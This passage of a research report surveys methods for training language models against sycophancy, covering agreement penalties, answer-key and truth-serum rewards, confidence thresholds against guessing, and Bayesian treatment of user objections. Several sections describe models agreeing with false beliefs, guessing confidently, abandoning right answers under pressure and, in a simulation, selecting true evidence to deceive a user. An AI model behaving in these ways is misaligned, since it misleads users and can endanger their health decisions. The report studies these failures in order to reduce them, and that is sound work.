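Supportiveness made the most difference. The model trained to emphasise it agreed inappropriately 6.0 percentage points more often than the one trained to suppress it. The difference was 4.7 points for narrative integrity (accepting the user's account of events), 4.0 for social harmony, and 3.7 each for responsiveness and user compliance. The wording of the rubrics helps to explain this. Under the supportiveness rubric, replies scored higher if they "validate their views" and lower if they challenged the user's position, so the scores did not distinguish supporting a person from endorsing their claim.

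Models trained to suppress these values agreed inappropriately only about one percentage point less often, on average, than a model trained with a neutral rubric, which did so 37.9% of the time. Suppressing empathy did not bring the rate below the neutral model's.

The rubrics also show what a developer might give up for that single point. The rubric that suppressed courtesy favoured corrections "without softening language, even if it makes the user uncomfortable", and the one that suppressed accessibility rewarded caveats even when they made an answer harder to follow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting models were less helpful or less pleasant to use, but a one-point improvement would not justify much loss of clarity or kindness.

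In a repeat of the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some of them, such as realistic expectations and clinical precision, reduced inappropriate agreement. All these results come from one small model, but they suggest rewriting the rubric for supportiveness before abandoning supportiveness altogether. A reply could then earn full marks for comforting someone while telling them they are wrong.

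### Knowing which beliefs are false

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector for replies that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small purpose-built classifier or a probe, and acknowledge that all of them will make mistakes. Agreement can be hard to spot. For example, an assistant might offer diet and exercise tips to the user who stopped taking their tablets, accepting the decision without calling it a good one. If the detector misses such replies, they keep any reward from the raters' approval without a penalty, so training may make them more common.

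Current detectors of inappropriate agreement are probably good enough for research but risky to train against. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an AI grader that matched the majority view of three human annotators on 92% of 299 replies. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that most of the annotators considered acceptable. When the researchers gave the same replies from preference data to three different AI graders, any two agreed on whether a reply was inappropriately agreeable only 71 to 78% of the time.

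The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, so the method still needs a standard of correctness even though it keeps human ratings. Shapira and colleagues could take this standard from the answer keys of their factual questions, but the labels were not always sensible. One of their sample prompts, "What is your favorite color? I think the answer is Blue", contains no false belief to correct.

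True and false are too few categories for the beliefs people express outside a quiz. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed seven, including contested claims, claims that rest on faith or values, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. For example, a developer could not label a user's belief that stopping their tablets was a good decision without knowing what their doctor had said.

Papadatos and Freedman first trained their probe on matters of opinion, counting agreement with the user as sycophantic. Without a standard of truth, the probe learnt to penalise all agreement, which would include agreeing that the earth is round. They had to add questions with known answers, about whether lines from film reviews were positive or negative, and count agreement as sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a training reward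 that combines an agreement penalty with credit for following the evidence supplied in the prompt. That evidence provides a standard, but most users don't attach any to their questions.

Penalising all agreement would also discard human raters' useful preference for replies that don't challenge a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this preference in all three datasets they examined. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred replies were 4.1 percentage points less likely than the rejected ones to challenge such a user, and only 2.0 points more likely to agree inappropriately. An assistant trained to contradict everyone would challenge a user whose doctor had approved stopping the tablets, which is no more useful than agreeing with a user whose doctor had not approved it.

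The penalty requires less knowledge than a full answer key. A developer can know that muscle doesn't turn into fat without having a reference answer about what happens to the body when someone stops exercising. But the penalty also catches fewer errors, because it doesn't apply to a reply that rejects the user's false belief and replaces it with another falsehood.

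## Rewarding true answers and admitted ignorance

When a question has a known correct answer, a developer can train an assistant without asking anyone which reply they prefer. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia whatever the user believes. A program compares each reply with the answer key, or a second model does when the right answer can be worded in many ways. A reply that matches gets a reward of 1, and any other reply gets 0.

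The prompt can include the user's opinion, but the opinion has no effect on the reward, so agreeing with a mistaken user earns nothing. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, this way on 800 true/false questions, each with a user's opinion. They then asked it 100 new questions, each once with an opinion and once without. Adding the opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the questions before training and 5% after. The model's accuracy with the opinion present rose by 17 percentage points.

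Rewarding a small model for matching an answer key can remove much of its sycophancy, at least on short factual questions. But this reward is also flawed, because it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

### Why a score of 1 or 0 teaches guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

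If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, "I don't know" never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores better, so a developer who compares models by score will prefer it. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

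Some hallucinations begin in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to have seen that birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts like these, a model that fits its training text well should have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

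That result applies to models trained only to predict text, and later training could teach them to abstain. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful. Models also have some of the information they need to abstain well. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 assigned to a multiple-choice answer was close to the answer's actual chance of being right, but the match was worse afterwards.

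Rater preference can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this bias. Replacing raters with an answer key removes that incentive to bluff, but it still rewards guessing if the key gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

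Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by following the instruction. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

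| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure | Expected score if 97% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.94 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.88 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −7.0 | −3.0 | +0.40 |

The threshold makes the reward depend on the stakes of the situation. A threshold near 0 suits brainstorming, where the user will throw away the bad ideas. If the user who stopped their blood-pressure tablets asks what dose to restart on, a wrong number could put them in hospital. A threshold of 0.95 may be reasonable there, so a model that is 80% sure should say it doesn't know and send them to a pharmacist. If it is 80% sure of a film's release date, it should answer.

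Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because no imperfect model can be best for both small and large hidden penalties. A model that answers more readily does better if the penalty is small, and one that abstains more often does better if it is large. When the threshold is stated, the same model can adjust its behaviour and be best at every setting. The researchers call this skill behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by varying the threshold and measuring how the model's accuracy and error rate change.

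Someone still has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold that goes with it. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For a test, they accept arbitrary or even random thresholds, provided the instructions state them. But people rarely state a threshold when they ask an assistant a question. A hospital could set one for its own dosing tool, but a general chatbot would have to infer the stakes from the question, and its developer would have to decide which inferences to reward. Users could set the threshold themselves, but someone impatient for a dose may well ask for a best guess.

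Giving abstention a score of 0 is also a judgement. "I don't know" does little harm when the user can ask a nearby pharmacist, and much more when the user has nobody else to ask.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. An assistant can also hedge, ask a question or leave out the detail it doubts. For example, an assistant that isn't sure of Kalai's exact birthday might still know that it falls in autumn. Web search doesn't remove the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. The paper's case for thresholds is theoretical, and it reports no experiment in which a model was trained with them.

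### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

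Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the benchmark's current version, defines its main measure of guessing, the "hallucination rate", as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). A model that abstained whenever it didn't know would score 0%.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. At medium effort, Carbon's rate is 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Carbon and Opus 5.5 score almost the same on Artificial Analysis' overall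 index of ability, so a model can be capable without habitually guessing.

Developers can also reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but it comes from a newer version of the test, so it doesn't show whether the model guesses more than its predecessor.

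A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and abstains or answers partially on about 9%. So it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but only a small share of its answers overall are wrong.

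The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, the same penalty as a threshold of 0.5. In November 2025, when the benchmark was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so Fable's 67 is a large improvement. But a threshold of 0.9 subtracts 9 points for each wrong answer, and the same answers would total about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A model that said "I don't know" to everything would score higher, at 0. Fable might abstain more often if the instructions stated the penalty.

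Artificial Analysis also includes this benchmark in its overall index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. At least one general leaderboard therefore gives models some credit for admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

### Rewarding honest answers without an answer key

People have to write and check answer keys, and many questions have none. In their main experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B without one. They adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for getting honest answers to questions that nobody can check. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents themselves predicted. The training repeats four steps:

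1. The model receives a true/false question together with a user's opinion, and writes 64 separate responses.
2. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true".
3. A program gives each response a score for its answer and a score for its prediction, and adds them. The prediction scores higher the closer it comes to the actual split among the 64.
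4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with above-average totals more likely.

The formula for the answer is:

answer score = log(share of the group giving this answer / share the group predicted)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the 64 predictions. Suppose the user says a statement is false, 48 of the responses call it true, and 16 agree with the user. All 64 predict that 60% will say "true", but the actual share is 75%. Each "true" scores log(0.75/0.60), or about +0.22, and each "false" scores log(0.25/0.40), or about −0.47. Training therefore favours "true", although the program has no information about which answer is right.

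The rule favours honesty because all 64 responses come from the same model. Unlike a response that copies the user, one that reports the model's own leaning is evidence of how the others lean, and such answers tend to be more common than the group predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers score higher than copied ones on average across questions, if the group is large enough and each response behaves like a rational respondent trying to maximise its score. This holds even when some of the group is copying. They don't prove that training will then reduce sycophancy. If all 64 responses copied the user and confidently predicted that the others would too, they would all score zero, and training would not correct the copying.

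In the experiment, the share of answers that changed with the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, about the same as with the answer key. Accuracy when the user's opinion was present rose 13 points, from 80% to 93%, compared with 17 points for the answer key. The researchers trained each version once and tested it on only 100 questions, so the small differences between the two methods may be due to chance.

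The method needs a lot of computing because the model writes 64 responses to every question. A simpler method, which uses labelled example answers to train the model to ignore the user's opinion, reduced the changes to 1% with roughly an eightieth of the computing. The truth serum makes most sense for a developer with plenty of computing power and few labelled answers.

The method produced no statistically clear improvement on the same true/false test in three other small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on the answer score alone, it gave one answer to almost everything, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. A model that always says "true" never gives in to a user, so it would score as perfectly free of sycophancy on a test that only counts changed answers. The researchers could not explain why training on the prediction score alone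 worked nearly as well as the full method.

Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness". The reward brings out what the model already believes. If the model believed that feeling fine meant a person's blood pressure was under control, the training would help it keep saying so, even to a user who knew better. The test results fit this account. The model became more accurate when users stated an opinion, but when they didn't, its accuracy fell by 2 points, well within chance. It had stopped abandoning correct answers it could already give, and there is no sign that it had learnt new ones. Developers therefore have to measure sycophancy and correctness separately.

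### How true statements can lead to a false belief

Even an assistant that never says anything false can mislead a user over a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model. Delusional spiralling is the paper's term for becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief through long conversations with a chatbot. The model simulates an ideally rational user, who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

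In their example, the user starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, and the truth is that they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with a probability that matches their current belief.
2. The assistant looks at two news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
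3. The assistant passes on one headline. An impartial assistant picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports what the user has just said.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the assistant picked at random.

Chandra and colleagues first let the sycophantic assistant invent headlines, then restricted it to real ones. The restricted assistant can still mislead. An impartial assistant passes on a misleading headline 40% of the time. After the user says "dangerous", the sycophantic assistant passes one on whenever at least one of its two headlines is misleading, which is 64% of the time. After the user says "safe", it does so only when both are misleading, which is 16% of the time.

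The user's only mistake is to treat selected evidence as a random sample. Each misleading headline multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. Two in a row raise the user's belief from 50% to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. The user then says "dangerous" more often and so receives more misleading headlines. Once the belief passes about 71%, the next headline is more likely to mislead than to inform, and the conversation tends to push the user further from the truth.

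Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened less often when the assistant was restricted to true headlines, but still significantly more often than with an impartial assistant, even when the restricted assistant was sycophantic in only one round out of ten.

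The researchers then simulated users who knew that the assistant might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. This helped the users but did not fully protect them. They were more vulnerable to an assistant that selected real headlines than to one that could invent them. The researchers suggest that selecting true headlines leaves fewer statistical traces for the user to detect.

These simulations involved no real people, and the simulated user's only source of information was the assistant. Someone who also talks to a doctor or reads a newspaper gets evidence that the assistant did not select, which should make a spiral less likely. The researchers chose their numbers somewhat arbitrarily, although they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. The simulations show that selective truth can mislead a careful person, but they don't measure how often this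 happens in real life.

The same selection can happen within a single reply. An assistant could tell the user who stopped their tablets that these drugs can cause dizziness, that losing weight can lower blood pressure, and that some people do stop treatment with their doctor's agreement. All three statements are true, so a grader that checked them one by one would give the reply full marks. But the reply omits the fact the user most needs, that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. The grader could penalise this omission only if its criteria specified which facts a good answer had to include.

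## When the user's objection should change the answer

The agreement penalty and the answer key both treat a user's opinion as a possible source of error, but it can also be a source of information. Suppose the assistant has told the user who stopped their blood-pressure tablets that this was probably a mistake. If the user replies, "I don't think that's right," the assistant learns almost nothing. But if they reply, "My doctor took me off them in June because my blood pressure kept dropping too low," the right answer changes, and continuing to warn them would be bad advice.

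Deference means changing an answer because the user, or another source, says otherwise. It is legitimate when the new information justifies the change, but not when the model gives the user's word more weight than it deserves. Training a model simply to stand firm would reduce both kinds of deference, so a developer needs a way to tell them apart.

### Giving way to a user who is right

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers, arguing for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. It called a change to a right answer "progressive sycophancy", which occurred in 43.5% of cases, and a change to a wrong answer "regressive sycophancy", which occurred in 14.7%. The study's overall sycophancy rate of 58% adds the two, so about three-quarters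 of what it counted as sycophancy was models accepting a correction.

Fanous and colleagues themselves describe agreement with a correct user as desirable, so "sycophancy" is an odd name for it. But a high progressive rate doesn't show good judgement, because a model that gives in to every user will also accept every valid correction.

Whether the new answer is correct doesn't show whether the model was right to defer to the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change by the support available when the model made it. A model acts sensibly if it abandons a right answer because of a misprint in a normally reliable textbook, but it is only lucky if it reaches the right answer because the user sounded annoyed.

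One way to detect illegitimate deference is to present the same argument in different ways and compare the model's responses. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a counterargument more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when the models judged both sides at the same time. Because the argument was the same in both cases, its quality can't explain the extra agreement.

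### How much an objection is worth

Bayes' rule gives an ideal answer to how far an objection should move a model. The objection matters to the extent that people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones:

new odds of being right = old odds × (chance of an objection if right / chance of an objection if wrong)

Suppose a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Users object to 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so an objection halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The model should keep its answer but express less certainty. If the objection comes from an expert who disputes only 5% of right answers but still 60% of wrong ones, the odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25%, and the model should give up its answer.

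| Who objects | Confidence before | Objects to right answers | Objects to wrong answers | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 80% | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| Expert | 80% | 5% | 60% | 25% |
| Ordinary user | 99.9% | 30% | 60% | 99.8% |
| Expert | 99.9% | 5% | 60% | 98.8% |

The same objection can justify changing one answer and not another. An assistant that is 99.9% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should keep that answer even if a geographer disagrees, though it might ask whether it and the geographer are talking about the same thing.

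A second "Are you sure?" is hardly evidence that the answer is wrong, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether the model is right or wrong. If the model treated each repetition as new evidence, its confidence would fall from 80% to 67%, then 50%, then 33%, and it would abandon a good answer only because the user persisted.

In a real conversation, nobody knows these percentages. The model's confidence may be badly calibrated, and a user who claims to be a cardiologist may not be one. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses Bayesian reasoning as a baseline for measuring sycophancy, because counting changed answers can misclassify a rational update as a capitulation. The accuracy of this measurement depends on the assumptions about what a rational model would believe.

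A model rewarded for correct final answers learns how informative objections are in its training data. If researchers include only users who object to correct answers, every objection implies that the first answer was correct. The model can then get full reward by never changing its answer, and it will do badly when a user has spotted a real mistake. The training data also needs users whose objections are right, with the kinds of reasons that real users give.

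### Resisting users and ignoring better sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad asked whether models defer to users to win their approval or because they update on whatever appears in the prompt. They gave four frontier models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it.

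The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but a credible expert or reference work influenced them far more than the user did. The better a source's stated track record, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to adopt the source's.

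The researchers also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much as before. This suggests that the models were giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence rather than tailoring the answer to an audience. Approval could still be the original cause, since a habit learnt from pleasing raters could persist when there is nobody to please.

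Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then added questions that the models had initially got wrong, with the user or source supporting the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. The user figures make Opus look much less sycophantic, but since it also rarely adopted the credible source's suggestions, it may simply hold its answers more firmly. That would be reasonable where it was right but harmful where it was wrong.

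The researchers altered one model at a time, so differences in firmness between models can't explain these results. They instructed models not to be sycophantic and, in two small open models, also adjusted internal activity associated with sycophancy. Both measures reduced deference to reliable sources as well as to users. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones, where 1 would mean that they moved in exact proportion.

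The researchers next looked for a shared mechanism in the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using 512 examples of sycophancy, they identified 1,000 of the models' billions of weights that supported it and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, even on new questions and with new wording, and their general abilities barely changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and software tools when their own answers were wrong.

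When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. When they repeated the original sycophancy search with new examples, they found 70 to 85% of them. The mechanisms for sycophancy and for deference to reliable sources therefore overlap but are not identical, so it might be possible to change one without changing the other.

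None of these interventions trained a model both to resist weak claims and to accept strong ones. The trade-off they revealed may have arisen because they weren't targeted enough, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad expect that separating the two behaviours will take targeted training. Until someone separates them, a developer who reports that a model gives in to users less often should also report how often it accepts a good correction. Fixing factual deference may not fix flattery, because the researchers found no consistent evidence that it shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or validating their moral views.

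### Where in training models learn to give way

If RLHF creates sycophancy, models should become sycophantic when developers start training them on preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from five families of small open models. The checkpoints included base models, which had learnt only to predict text, and later versions trained on example replies and then on preferences.

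The researchers measured two quantities for each multiple-choice question. The lead is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Both are measured in log odds, so they correspond directly to Bayes' rule. In the example above, the ordinary user's objection should produce a push of about 0.7, and the expert's should produce one of about 2.5. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

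Later training made all the models much surer of their answers, while their accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points. They therefore changed fewer answers when a suggestion came before the question, although the suggestion often pushed them at least as hard as it had pushed the base model. A low rate of changed answers may only mean that a model is very sure of itself, even when it is wrong.

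Base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim shifted their answers more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared the base and final versions on ten such contrasts, across all the model families and four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same source had more influence in both versions.

The tendency to give way in conversation came mostly from training after the base model stage. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52% of those they held most firmly. A specific suggestion had a larger effect. "I think the answer is X" changed 12 to 52% of correct answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100% when it came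 after the model had answered. Several models abandoned their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest, which is not a sensible way to weigh evidence.

This habit was already present after training on example replies, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open model families and three sycophancy benchmarks. After training on example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final stage that rewarded checkable answers. Removing raters from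 the reward therefore doesn't guarantee a less agreeable model.

The two studies disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues applied SycEval's method to another set of mathematics and medical questions and found that base models abandoned right answers 59 to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after training on example replies. Differences between the tests might explain the disagreement. Yao and colleagues used an objection with no supporting argument and read a single-letter answer, while Yang and colleagues used written rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, and had another model judge free-form replies. A base model may ignore a bare objection but still be swayed by an argument, since it already treats claims in its prompt as evidence.

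The RLHF explanation is therefore incomplete. Preference training can amplify agreement, as the theory behind the agreement penalty predicts, but in these models it often didn't, and much of the behaviour appeared before that training. Human approval may still have influenced the models indirectly, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example replies. These were also small models, so the findings don't rule out user feedback as a cause of the April 2025 ChatGPT update's behaviour. They do mean that a developer who replaces the reward signal should also check the example replies.

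### Training a model to counter, ask or adapt

In *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2026), the model chooses one of three actions before writing each reply: counter the user's belief, ask for clarification, or adapt to the user. In one of the paper's examples, a self-described nutrition expert plans to eat 450 calories a day, and the model counters that this is dangerous. In another, a user thinks authentic carbonara contains cream. The model says it doesn't but offers a version with cream, adapting to the user's taste without accepting the false claim.

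During training, a simulated user asks questions, sometimes with a misleading hint. In simplified form, the reward is:

reward = η × accuracy − α × questions asked − β × needless contradictions − γ × agreement with the hint

The four coefficients set the balance between getting the answer right, asking questions, contradicting the user and agreeing. A contradiction counts as needless when the user gave no hint. If η is 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, accepting a wrong hint scores −0.5, countering it with the right answer scores 1, and asking one question before giving the right answer scores 0.9. Asking is worthwhile only if the user's reply raises the expected score by more than the penalty for asking.

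For each question, the model generates several conversations with different coefficients. The program groups them by the actions taken, picks the group with the highest average reward, and trains the model to imitate the best conversation in that group. A second component learns to predict suitable coefficients from the user's message, so nobody has to set them during use. Developers can still override the predicted coefficients, for example to require maximum objectivity in a medical tool.

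Ranaldi and Pucci tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. On general multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that followed a misleading hint fell from 41–50% to 8–12%. On questions of opinion about philosophy, politics and language research, it fell from 80–89% to 25–32%. Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions with misleading hints rose from 44.8% to 64.5%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary preference training (DPO). The falls were similar in multilingual versions of the tests. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper also reports that training corrected only 30–54% of previously sycophantic answers on average, which is hard to reconcile with such large falls.

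The hints in the experiments were wrong, so the results give little evidence about whether the trained models would listen to a user who was right. After training, the models were slightly more accurate with a misleading hint than without one, so they may have learnt to rule out whatever the user suggested. The reward formula also penalises agreeing with a hint even when the hint is correct. If γ is greater than η, a model would get a higher reward for contradicting a correct user than for agreeing.

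Testing the method with correct hints would be a simple next step. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model should also keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and give way less as its confidence rises. None of their 13 checkpoints did all three, but each behaviour appeared in some of them, so the combination may be achievable.

### What experts count as sycophancy

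Anyone writing a training target against sycophancy also has to define the term. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects. About 94% agreed that it was a significant problem in current AI systems, and nearly 89% agreed that RLHF or similar preference training was its main cause. The studies of training stages have since weakened the case for that cause.

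The same researchers also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer after pushback had the highest average, 2.1, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.7. Subtler ways of pleasing a person, such as a deferential tone, averaged close to zero. The survey's designers classed a change from a wrong answer to a right one as non-sycophantic, whereas SycEval calls it "progressive sycophancy". Ye and colleagues describe that term differently, as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal.

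Experts disagreed so much that the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a developer would need about 18 experts per reply to reach 0.8, which is too expensive for most training data. If developers only told a grader to penalise sycophancy, much of the training target would therefore depend on that grader's interpretation.

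*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) identifies sycophancy by a rule with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less faithful to the evidence. Neither warmth alone nor changing an answer because of better evidence meets the third condition. The rule has been tried on only 48 examples, and applying the third condition still takes judgement. For objections, a developer could make it more concrete by rewarding the assistant for changing an answer when the user supplies a relevant fact, a sound argument or a credible source, and for keeping it when the user supplies only displeasure. For example, an assistant that has warned a user about their tablets should drop the warning when it learns what the doctor decided in June, but not when the user merely repeats that they feel fine.

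## Medical answers graded by a model against doctors' criteria

A separate rubric for each conversation leaves the grader much less to interpret than a general instruction to penalise sycophancy, because an expert has already decided what a good reply to that message would contain. OpenAI took this approach in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that it released in May 2025.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians practising across 60 countries, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The Decoder reported that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), so the average conversation has nearly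 ten.

### How a rubric turns a reply into a score

Each criterion describes something a reply might do. It carries up to 10 points if that would be good and as few as −10 if it would be harmful. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether the reply meets each criterion, with no partial credit. A program then calculates:

score = points for all the criteria met / total positive points available

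Here is an invented rubric in HealthBench's style, applied to the three replies from the start of this report to the user who stopped taking their blood-pressure tablets because they felt fine.

| Criterion | Points | Praise | Blunt correction | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that feeling well doesn't show that blood pressure is under control | +8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Asks whether a doctor agreed to the change | +7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
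| Advises contacting a doctor promptly | +7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Names symptoms that need emergency care | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Approves of stopping without knowing the reason | −9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Says to restart without knowing which drug it was | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Total, out of 30 | | −6 | −3 | 25 |
| Score | | −20% | −10% | 83% |

The explained correction wins easily, and whether the user enjoyed reading it has no effect on the result.

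HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, several of which test whether a reply fits the situation. When there may be an emergency, the right advice depends on the urgency, so a rubric can reward telling someone with crushing chest pain to go to hospital immediately and penalise telling someone with a cold to do the same. When the user has left out a fact that would change the advice, the rubric can reward asking for it. Other criteria check whether the reply suits the reader. A nurse who asks about a drug may want the dose and the interactions, while a worried parent needs to know what to do right away.

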